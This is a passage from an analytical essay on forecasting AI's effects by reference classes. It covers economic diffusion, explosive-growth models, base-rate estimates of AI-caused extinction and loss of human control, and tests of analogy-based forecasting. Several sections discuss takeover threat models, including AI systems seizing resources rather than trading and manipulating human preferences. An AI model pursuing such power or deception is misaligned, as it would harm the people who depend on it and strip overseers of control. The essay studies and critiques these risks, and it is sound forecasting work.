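| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn and to change habits | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software made by each company for itself | Changes to organisations, laws and customs | Economic statistics |

At the product stage, the main obstacle is getting AI to do reliably what it can already do. In his talk at the conference, Narayanan described an agent that could order food online but sent it to the wrong address. People tolerate a voice assistant that plays the wrong song one time in ten, but they won't use an agent that sends one in ten orders to the wrong place. He expects companies to fix such errors slowly, as the makers of self-driving cars did. A car that can safely drive 100 miles collects data that helps it drive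 1,000, and each tenfold improvement takes a couple of years. At that rate, getting from 100 miles to a million would take about eight years.

Adoption depends on people's habits, which change at about the same speed however good the technology is. Narayanan notes that people still argue over questions they could settle with a Google search, 25 years after Google appeared. Adaptation takes longest because many people have to change together. For example, if AI makes software very cheap to write, each company might make its own instead of buying the same program as everyone else. This would transform the software industry, and Narayanan thinks the change would take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, he and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious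 drawbacks.

These limits affect some kinds of work more than others. Developers have to test a self-driving car on real roads to find its mistakes, but a coding agent can run a program's tests thousands of times in an afternoon. The agent can therefore improve much faster, at least on the parts of the job that tests can check. Tax preparation is somewhere in between, since software can check the arithmetic but may have no record of the client's second home.

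The claim about invention has held up least well. Narayanan said in July 2025 that the period of rapid advances was already over, because developers had used up most of the internet's text and models would now have to learn from experience at work. Models have since improved very quickly and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor gave a fair answer in the guide before most of this happened. They expect the economic effects to be slow even if capabilities advance fast, so they do not think a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. However, their argument now depends more on the later stages.

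They also predict that keeping AI under control will not be especially hard and will not need a scientific breakthrough. They acknowledge in the guide that this forecast is largely separate from the economic argument and that a reader could accept one without the other. The record of electrification supports only the economic argument, because electric motors had no ability to mislead factory owners.

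Fourteen months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They now call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but the drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe, and they complain that neither camp asks it.

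They have also become more interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in 2025 because, they argued, a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Kapoor and colleagues now want to measure progress towards it. They report that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which matters for deployment because reorganising a company is very open-ended work.

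### Whether AI is a tool or a new supply of workers

People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, and much of the delay came from the time they took to learn how. The motor could not help them. If AI systems became good enough to do the redesigning, they would shorten the delay that the comparison with electricity predicts. Employers can use a skilled immigrant without 30 years of reorganisation because she can ask questions, learn how the firm works and adjust. A company might take on a sufficiently capable AI system in the same way, and might be able to take on 1,000 copies of it.

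Some critics think that training in economics makes this possibility harder to see. They say economists tend to classify AI as "capital" rather than "labour" because it is not human, and then expect it to behave like other machines, which raise workers' output but do not apply for jobs or start companies. An AI system that could do those things would resemble labour in most of the ways that matter to a forecast.

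The critics also doubt that the market for such systems would stabilize. New workers in a country spend money and start businesses, so the amount of work is not fixed. Factories learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. AI workers would have both properties, since they could create new work and would cost less to produce as their numbers grew. Companies would keep making more of them as long as each one earned more than it cost. The precedent is humanity, which grew from a few thousand people to eight billion without running out of things to do.

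A further objection is that a technology can change daily life a great deal without adding much to gross domestic product (GDP), especially if it makes something nearly free. Another is that a party that is strong enough may gain more by taking what it wants than by trading, as colonial powers often did, even though economics courses teach that both sides gain from voluntary trade.

Economists have replied that economics can handle most of this. A market can balance supply and demand every day and still grow every year. Shortages of chips and electricity might slow the process. If AI changed most industries, the effect would eventually appear in GDP. Several also say that the disagreement is really about whether such capable AI is coming, which is a question for computer scientists. The reply about markets seems correct, but it does not rule out very fast growth, since a market in daily balance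 could also double every year. The point about taking instead of trading is about how AI systems would behave, which is a separate forecast, and adoption lags and growth models are little help in predicting that.

A related criticism is that economic models of a world with AGI keep assumptions that only make sense for people, namely that humans do all the consuming, that consumers have fairly stable preferences, and that the state enforces property rights. If AI systems owned property and spent money on their own aims, their spending would count as consumption in any useful sense. If they understood people far better than people understood them, they might shape human preferences much as parents shape a five-year-old's. One sceptical reader replied that the best-known predictions don't obviously depend on these assumptions. For example, a forecast that wages will shrink as a share of income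 could hold whether the consumers are people or machines. That seems right, and critics need to show which conclusions change. The criticism is stronger against claims about whether people would be better off, since those depend on whose preferences count.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects more directly to the choice of reference class. The essay argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting a technology, and only weak evidence about the technology itself. It says that earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools but left the thinking to them, whereas AI can replace some of that thinking. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that a slow change can still be unlike any before it. It also suggests that social media, search and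 smartphones, which spread over years rather than decades, are better comparisons than the personal computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this. The guide distinguishes making a product available from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Narayanan also argues that a job is more than a list of tasks. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Radiologists adopted AI enthusiastically, and demand for radiologists rose. Narayanan could not identify a particular task that kept them employed, and he suspects that the hardest parts of a job to automate lie between the tasks.

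Radiology is good evidence that a system can do most of a job's tasks without being able to do the whole job. But the AI systems that radiologists adopted mostly read images. None of them could phone a surgeon about an odd result, learn a hospital's routines or apply for a licence, so the example doesn't show how a more general AI worker would fare. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

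In David's history, the industries that electrified fastest were those putting up new buildings, because they had no investment in old shafts and belts to protect. Companies built around AI from the start might likewise avoid the reorganisation that slows established firms, and their competition could push those firms to adapt faster. A new law firm could have agents draft every contract from its first day, although it would still need licensed lawyers and clients willing to trust it.

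### Economic history as a record of acceleration

Electricity and computers spread while rich economies grew at a fairly steady pace. Over a much longer period, growth has sped up enormously, and some forecasters use this record to draw the opposite conclusion about AI.

Robin Hanson proposed such a class in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods, each with its own typical growth rate. The world economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years with farming, and every 6.3 years with industry. The 6.3-year figure covers only the industrial part of the model, and the whole world economy has grown more slowly because it still mixes the older mode of growth with the new one.

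Growth became about 246 times faster with farming and 144 times faster with industry. Another speedup of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. The economy also grew by a factor of a few hundred under each growth mode before the next one took over, so Hanson thought a new mode might begin within a century. He later named machine intelligence as the most likely cause.

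The evidence for this is weak, as Hanson said. Three modes give only two transitions, so the class is even smaller than that of general-purpose technologies. Nobody recorded the output of hunter-gatherers, so economists infer it mostly from rough guesses about population. Dividing history differently would also produce different ratios. The record does show that the growth rates of the past century are a bad guide to how fast an economy can grow. A farmer in 1500 who studied the previous thousand years would have found nothing to suggest that an economy could double within a generation.

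Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, relies less on fitting curves because it gives a reason for the acceleration. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at the roughly 3% typical of recent decades.

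For most of history, he argues, more output meant more food and so more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again, and growth sped up. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Output kept rising, but the number of workers and inventors no longer rose to match, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend its profits on more AI workers.

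Suppose a computer that costs 20,000 dollars can do work worth 60,000 dollars a year. If its owner spends a fifth of that, 12,000 dollars, on more computers, each machine pays for 0.6 of another every year. Even if a quarter of the machines wear out annually, their number grows by 35% a year. An employee who produces 60,000 dollars' worth of work may be just as profitable, but reinvesting the profit can't create a new worker in less time than it takes a child to grow up.

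A standard growth model gives an idea of how much automation this would take. Let output be

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital, including AI, and L is human labour. The exponent α is roughly the share of work that capital does. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so that keeping technology growing at the same percentage rate takes 2^β times as much research each time A doubles. If society spends a constant share of output on research, technology can grow steadily only if output grows β times as fast as A. Capital grows at the same rate as output in the long run. With a fixed human population, the growth rates must therefore satisfy

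g = g/β + αg

where g is the growth rate of output. Steady growth is possible only if α + 1/β equals exactly 1. If the sum is below 1, growth fades unless the population rises. If it is above 1, growth keeps speeding up.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated β at about 3 for the American economy. Capital's share of income, α, is around 0.4, so α + 1/β is about 0.73, below the threshold of 1. If AI raised α above two-thirds, the sum would pass 1. In this simple model, growth could begin to accelerate before machines did everything, but they would first have to do far more than they did in the age of electricity.

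Davidson takes the objections seriously. No country has come close to sustaining growth of 30% a year, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% for 150 years despite electricity, cars and computers. Most economists do not expect explosive growth. Research has also become less productive. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The model already allows for this decline through β, but β could be higher in the future than in the past.

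The most serious objection to the model is that it assumes enough capital can make up for a shortage of labour, which may not be true for some tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks can hold back the whole economy if they remain hard to improve, however cheap everything else becomes. Davidson weighed these points and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

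This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about bottlenecks, though the argument starts from the opposite direction. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, patients would still wait six years for each new drug. But AI could also supply many more candidates for trials, so the number of drugs approved each year might rise sharply if there were enough hospitals and volunteers to test them. How much growth speeds up would then depend on whether AI could replace some of the testing on people and whether regulators would accept the results.

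## Counting past cases: species, organisations and inventions

Economic history supplies cases for forecasting growth, but forecasting whether advanced AI might wipe people out, or take control of most of what they have, requires different ones. Freitas-Groff made what he believed was the first attempt to collect such cases and count their outcomes.

He estimated how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to people it would come to control. He calls his results priors, meaning starting estimates. The table gives his figures for the first fifty years of superhuman AI. Each class contains several counts, which he weighted by judgment to get the means.

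| Class | Extinction: range | Extinction: mean | Control: range | Control: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | almost 0 to 50% | 5.99% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | none | none |
| Governments and firms | none | none | 4.7 to 50% | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.94% | 1.25 to 17.8% | 13.67% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 34.3 to 69.3% | 30.5% |
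| Product defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | none | none |

Some of these entries are only proxies for the outcome he wanted to estimate. The figures for products are rates of serious defects, and the control figures for inventions are chances that a major invention transforms the world. At least one number must also be wrong, because the weighted mean of 30.5% is below the lowest figure in its range.

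### Newly capable species

Nick Bostrom has pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that people might end up in the same position with machines. To put numbers on this worry, Freitas-Groff began with megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, many of which disappeared from much of the world after humans arrived. About half of megafauna species died out, as did 67% of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species). He also projected from the current status of mammals of all sizes that 15.9% of mammal species would be extinct within a century.

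He then divided these figures by the number of comparable species. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knew the other seven had never driven another species to extinction. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. The average across about 450 primate species is 0.11%. He also included mammals that people had introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and new herbivores did not raise it.

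The choice of divisor changes the estimate 450-fold, far more than any uncertainty about mammoths does. He supports dividing by quoting the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observed that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. But AGI would by definition match people at most cognitive tasks, so it should resemble humans more than it resembles the average ape. That seems a good reason to use the undivided figure, although the class then contains only one newly capable species.

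A forecaster also has to choose which species to compare humans with. Humans are large and breed slowly, as mammoths did, but they are also numerous and live almost everywhere, like rats, which have done well alongside people. Half of megafauna species died out, while about a sixth of all mammal species are projected to do so.

Fifty years is also a very short time for a species. People took tens of thousands of years to spread around the world, so measured in calendar years, the human record implies almost no extinctions in the first fifty. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to this measure and half to one based on computation, which assumes that AI would do as much thinking in fifty years as humanity had done by the time of the extinctions, and cause as much damage.

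He trusts this class mainly because many arguments about AI are really about intelligence. If any intelligent agent tends to seek resources and protect itself, intelligent animals should too, so their history is a test of the idea. The main reason for doubt is that hunting and disease killed many of the animals, and AI would not need to hunt people for food. He answers that hunting is one way of using an ecosystem without regard for its other inhabitants, and AI might find another. People also have an advantage over the mammoths because they can design the AI.

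One comparison within the class is probably more useful than the class average. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. A plausible explanation is that animals there had time to adapt to people. If so, how fast AI improves may matter as much as how capable it eventually becomes.

### Threats, organisations, machines and products

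For the class of known extinction threats, Freitas-Groff gathered estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war and other dangers. The highest was for bioterrorism, with about a 1 in 90,000 chance each year of an attack that kills everyone, or about 1 in 1,800 over fifty years. He included this class because people argue that AI could also cause extinction, and because killing every person on Earth is very hard whatever the cause. He expects these figures to be too low for AI, because a system trying to kill people might look for survivors, which an asteroid does not do. But they could also be too high, because scientists have confirmed that large asteroids are dangerous and nobody has confirmed the same of superhuman AI.

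To supplement the qualitative case for comparing AI with governments and firms, he measured how much they control. Government spending was 43.7% of American GDP, governments employed 17.9% of workers in rich countries, and corporations held more than half of the world's assets. He also counted the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state, but this is a poor measure of control because citizenship doesn't give a government command of a person's savings. He concedes that an organisation's resources are hard to separate from its members' resources, and that members may hand theirs over more willingly than they would to a machine. He left extinction out of this class. For example, self-employment in the United States has fallen from nearly everyone to about 10%, but those workers were absorbed by companies and did not die out.

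He found existing AI systems the least informative class for estimating the chance of extinction, though they may seem the most natural one. He used a database of AI incidents going back to 1982, very few of which involved deaths, and extrapolated from it to eight billion deaths by fitting several standard curves. None of the curves passed a test of fit. Some gave a chance of zero, while the most pessimistic gave about 1 in 10,000 a year. His estimates for the economy extend a 2017 forecast of how much work machines could take over, so they predate the language models that companies now use.

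The incident data led him to notice how risk depends on the number of systems. If each system has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 100 systems does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Treating every AI company, patent or publication as a separate system raised his estimates by one or two orders of magnitude. Independence is an unrealistic assumption, as he says, particularly when many products run on the same model.

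Product defects are the best documented cases but the least relevant to forecasting AI. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years, and 8.2% for faults that could kill. Regulators or companies withdrew 1.35% of new drugs over safety problems. Recall rates also rise when a society cares more about safety, so a high rate can be a good sign. The estimated chance of dying from defective meat was about one in five billion. Averaging that with the share of cars under recall gives a number that is hard to interpret.

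### Estimating something that has never happened

Many past inventions could have looked threatening when they were new, and none of them has caused human extinction. This observed frequency of zero doesn't show that the chance is zero, just as a new driver's first seven trips without a crash don't show that the driver has no chance of crashing.

Bayesian statistics offers a way round this. Before looking at the record, the forecaster spreads belief over every possible value of the extinction rate, p. Freitas-Groff used a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose density is proportional to

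p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

It is symmetrical around 50%, with extra weight near 0 and 1. If the rate is p, the chance that n inventions all pass without an extinction is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the two expressions gives a new distribution, Beta(0.5, n + 0.5), and its mean is the estimate:

0.5 / (n + 1)

The effect is the same as adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary escape to the record. With seven inventions the estimate is 0.5/8, or about 6.3%, and with 80 it is 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

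These are roughly the highest and lowest of his estimates for inventions, both from the same history. He got about 80 by counting the inventions on a historical list for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. Grouping them into distinct categories left about nine. He got about seven by working out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks and applying that share to the past.

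The starting distribution matters too. Someone who considers every rate equally likely at the outset adds one whole imaginary extinction and one escape, so the estimate becomes

1 / (n + 2)

This gives 11.1% for seven inventions and 1.2% for 80, nearly double the earlier figures. Adding only a hundredth of each gives 0.14% for seven inventions. We can't tell from the record which estimate is right, because seven escapes in a row would happen 93% of the time if the rate were 1%, and almost always if it were one in a million.

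The record is better at ruling out high rates. Freitas-Groff also calculated the rate at which a run of n escapes would have only a 1% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.01 gives

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

or about 48% for seven inventions and 5.6% for 80. Even this limit is less secure than it looks, because nobody would be alive to count inventions in a world where one of them had killed everyone. Survivors would find a clean record however dangerous the inventions had been. He raises this problem for natural threats such as asteroids, and it applies to inventions as well.

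He expects the estimates from inventions to be too high, since they start from even odds and leave out everything else people know, including humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The figures for transformation are more robust because some inventions, such as writing, did transform the world. With k transformations in n cases, the estimate is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), and the 0.5 added to k matters less as k grows.

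### How the weights decide the answer

To combine the classes, Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to species, then to known threats, and much less to the others. The two leading classes are enough to show how much this choice matters. Their mean extinction figures are 6.69% and 0.00539%. With equal weights, the average is

0.5 × 6.69% + 0.5 × 0.00539% ≈ 3.3%

A forecaster who thinks asteroids and pandemics are the better guide might give species a weight of 10% and known threats 90%, which lowers the estimate to about 0.7%. In both cases, nearly all of the estimate comes from species, and giving more weight to known threats just lowers it.

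The method of averaging matters even more. He also calculated geometric means, which multiply the odds and take a root, so very small estimates can lower them a lot. The geometric mean of the two figures is about 0.2% with equal weights and about 0.01% with the 10:90 split. Across both methods and both weightings, the averages of these two figures differ by up to about 300-fold. Over all the classes, his arithmetic mean is about 4% and his geometric mean is about 0.03%.

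The arithmetic mean is right for a forecaster who thinks one class is the correct guide but doesn't know which, and who weights each class by its chance of being correct. If there is a 10% chance that AI will affect people as new species affect old ones, that possibility alone adds about 0.67 percentage points to the estimated risk, however low the estimates from other classes, such as asteroid impacts. A geometric mean makes more sense when every estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, which is hard to believe of estimates based on car recalls and mammoth extinctions.

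### Reference-class tennis

With so much freedom, people can easily choose the class that gives the answer they already favour. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) starts with a contributor to the forum LessWrong who had dismissed the idea of a sudden leap in machine intelligence by classing it with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson placed the same event among the historical jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play "reference class tennis", he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design after billions of years of evolution, and would predict enormous change. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled their class.

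His main point was that much of the evidence for the outside view comes from tasks such as homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it, as they usually did. A student's next essay is as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other, so the earlier ones are a good guide to it. Self-improving AI is much less like farming than one essay is like another. The outside view's success with essays therefore gives little reason to prefer extrapolating from history to arguing about how AI works, and even less reason to tell people to stop arguing.

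Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with many other arguments and had never treated his projection as final. He added that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are also abstractions, and that people should check how well these have worked in the past. That seems fair, since reasoning about causes also requires choosing which features matter. But most of Freitas-Groff's classes would fail the barrel test. For example, the extinct animals of Australia and the Americas have more in common with each other than with people facing a computer program.

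Kokotajlo thought that most appeals to the "outside view" involved no reference class, and he wanted people to stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had heard people use both terms for the same model of AI progress. He did not object to reference classes themselves. A forecaster who names a reference class has to expect questions about why it is the right one, whereas "the outside view" sounds as if there were only one class to use.

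In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) recommended consulting many reference classes but explained why that isn't enough. To predict how long Kim Jong-un will live, a demographer might look at North Korean men his age, while a political scientist might look at dictators, because they have different models of what might kill him.

When a reader suggested giving each class a weight, Manheim answered that a better model would help more. His example was Tesla's share price, which had recently risen so fast that past prices were useless as a guide. A forecaster who treats the price as a random walk, in which each change is unpredictable, can use the size of past changes instead, and the choice of similar companies for the class matters less. Nobody has a model of that quality for superhuman AI. Averaging many classes may still cancel some errors, but it cannot show that any of them is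 relevant.

Freitas-Groff accepts that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but replies that a count should start the discussion, not settle it. For example, a forecaster would have to rely on the megafauna figures alone to put the probability of extinction above 50%.

That dependence shows up among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks exploring why they disagreed. The worried group tended to start from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species, and the sceptics from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen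 from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

### How much weight the counts can bear

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects this approach. Insurers can tolerate estimates that may differ by 20% depending on the class of drivers they use. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the extinction of animals is no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Past forecasts are also little help in deciding whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise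 finds no precedents or close analogies from which to infer the risk.

They are right that the counts cannot supply a probability precise enough to justify a costly law, but it goes too far to say that the counts provide nothing. The human record is evidence that a more capable newcomer can destroy others without setting out to. With only species and known threats in the average, an estimate of extinction risk below 0.1% requires giving species a weight of less than about 1.4%. Few people who have thought about the comparison could be so sure that it is irrelevant. But this argument takes the 6.69% figure for species as given, and a forecaster who divided every human figure by 450 could reach a very low estimate without giving species so little weight.

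CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests that it is better to report such results as a range. Suppose a die has one face that certainly carries a star, three that might and two that don't. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. A single number in between would hide the fact that most of the uncertainty comes from not having seen the faces. The same is true of Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction by 2070, so his range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is more informative than either of his averages.

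His arithmetic mean of about 4% is close to some other estimates, but they support it only weakly. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0 and 70%. The survey question set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' closer agreement probably reflects their training text, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

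Freitas-Groff was surprised that his estimates for control, which average 16 to 26%, were so much higher than those for extinction. The difference comes partly from how the outcomes are defined. AI agents could do 30% of a company's work while the company still decided what they did, so a forecast that AI will do a large share of the work is about deployment, not behaviour.

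## How accurate analogies and past trends have been

No one will be able to score Freitas-Groff's estimates for decades, if ever. But forecasters have applied similar methods to smaller questions whose answers we now know, such as how a strike would end or how many DVD players Americans would buy. In some of these tests, forecasters compared a new case with similar old ones. In others, they extended a trend, which treats a technology's own past as the reference class for its future.

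### Eight conflicts

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, suspected that people who forecast by analogy think of one case that supports their view and then stop looking. For example, American officials who approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a British oil port that had not been open long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

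*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tests a more careful procedure. An expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates how similar each is to the present conflict from 0 to 10, and notes which possible outcome each implies. An administrator then forecasts the outcome implied by the highest-rated case. For a hostile takeover bid in the telephone industry, one expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover implied a sale at about the price first offered, so that became the forecast.

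Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper of the same title describes the test in detail. They used eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary so the experts would not recognise them. In one, nurses threatened to strike over pay, and in another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The experts chose from a list of three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, so random guesses would have been right 28% of the time.

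| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew only one | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who relied on their own judgement barely beat guessing, and forecasts based on analogies were more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts. Neither experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the case with colleagues made the experts' forecasts more accurate. Forecasts were better when an administrator used a rule to derive them from the experts' analogies than when the experts made the final prediction themselves. Experts who made their own predictions after listing their analogies were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where they went against their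 analogies, they were right only 25% of the time, whereas the administrator's rule would have been right 45% of the time.

The high scores of experts who knew several analogies are harder to interpret. Those experts may have been better forecasters anyway, or they may have been judging common kinds of dispute that anyone would find easier to predict. Eight conflicts is also a small sample. Analogies did best in the dispute over the dam, where they were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for unaided judgement. Without that dispute, the averages would be 39% for analogies and 29% for unaided judgement. In the telephone takeover, analogies were right only 8% of the time, much worse than guessing, so most of the precedents must have been misleading.

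Later summaries make the method look stronger than this. In their review *Demand Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2012) credit structured analogies with a 41% improvement over unaided judgement. That matches the reduction in errors among experts who were right 60% of the time, but across all forecasts, errors fell by 21%.

The review also describes a test in which Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer forecast the box-office revenue of 19 films before their release. Raters picked similar films from a database, and the researchers adjusted the resulting forecasts for advertising and sequels. The errors were less than half those of a simple statistical model. Films may suit the method unusually well because revenue is known for so many earlier ones.

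Role-playing did better than analogies on the same eight conflicts. Students played the parties to each dispute and negotiated until they reached a decision, which usually took 30 to 60 minutes. Forecasts based on these decisions had 57% fewer errors than those of unaided experts. Simply asking people to think about the other side's position did not help. Green and Armstrong's explanation is that the way several parties react to one another is too complicated to work out in one's head.

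### Forecasting sales from earlier products

Companies have to decide how many units of a new product to make before anyone has bought one. They often use a model that the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969, in which the rate of new purchases is

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

Y is the number of people who have bought the product so far, and m is the number who eventually will. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which the remaining people buy without being influenced by existing buyers, for example after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest.

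Suppose a million households will eventually buy a new kind of television, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.45. Sales start at about 20,000 a year, all to innovators. Once 200,000 households own one, innovators among the remaining 800,000 buy at a rate of 0.02 × 800,000, or 16,000 a year, and imitators buy at a rate of 0.45 × 0.2 × 800,000, or 72,000 a year. Sales keep growing until slightly less than half of the households have bought, and then decline because so few potential buyers are left.

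Forecasters can't measure p and q for a product that isn't on sale yet, so they borrow them from earlier products. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested this on American consumer electronics. They fitted the model to sales up to 1995 for 23 products from before that year, including camcorders, cordless telephones and black-and-white televisions. They then used the results to forecast the sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. The table shows the average error in a year's sales, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

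| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best single analogy, chosen in hindsight | 30.1% |
| All 23 earlier products, averaged | 53.3% |
| The five most similar, averaged | 53.4% |
| A formula based on the product's features | 53.8% |
| The three most similar, averaged | 59.4% |
| The single most similar | 64.9% |
| One earlier product chosen at random | 69.3% |
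| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69.0% and 103.1% |

Picking the most similar product was hardly better than picking one at random, and the small difference could easily have been luck. Goodwin and colleagues compared products on 13 features, such as portability, whether the product was mainly for entertainment, and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy one. Some of these features were related to p and q, but others probably weren't, and the irrelevant ones may have cancelled out the benefit of matching on the relevant ones.

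A good analogy usually existed, but the forecasters had no way to recognise it in advance. The best one for each product, chosen with hindsight, gave an average error of 30.1%, less than half the error of a random choice. For DVD players, the product that looked most similar gave an error of 113%, while an average of the five most similar gave 15.7%.

Averaging several products helped because their peculiarities partly cancelled out. Most of the benefit came from the first five or six products, even when Goodwin and colleagues chose them at random. This supports the CeSIA textbook's advice to average a few historical examples. In the conflict study, however, pooling analogies got 39 to 40% of forecasts right, compared with 46% for following each expert's closest analogy. This may be because outcomes such as a strike's success or failure can't be usefully averaged the way sales rates can.

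An error of 53% means that if a product sells a million units in an average year, the forecast for a given year is typically wrong by more than half a million. This figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Goodwin and colleagues took the size of each market, m, from the new product's own sales. A real forecaster would have to guess m as well. They also left out earlier products whose sales did not fit the model sensibly.

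Goodwin and colleagues compared 54 products launched between 1815 and 1991, in five groups ranging from farm machinery to medical equipment. After allowing for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference between the groups in p or q, the Bass model's coefficients of innovation and imitation. Two kinds of electrical appliance could spread as differently as an appliance and a tractor. Knowing the category of these products would have helped a forecaster very little, although people who argue about AI often assume that the main task is to put it in the right category.

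### How the older products became a poor guide

Part of the error came from a change that no choice among the older products could have fixed. The later products spread faster. To measure the change, Goodwin and colleagues fitted this equation to both sets:

q = 0.449 + 0.485D − 0.00862n − 0.0201Dn

D is 1 for the later products and 0 for the earlier ones, and n is the number of years of sales data. The equation includes n because the Bass model tends to overestimate q when the sales record is short, which could have made recent products seem to spread faster than they did.

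They concluded that q had risen by about 0.49. That figure applies only to a product with no sales data, because the last term of the equation reduces the rise as n grows. With ten years of data, the average for the later products, the equation gives a rise of 0.28, from 0.36 to 0.65. The last term is not statistically significant, so the true rise could be closer to either figure.

In the Bass model, adoption peaks after

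ln(q/p) / (p + q)

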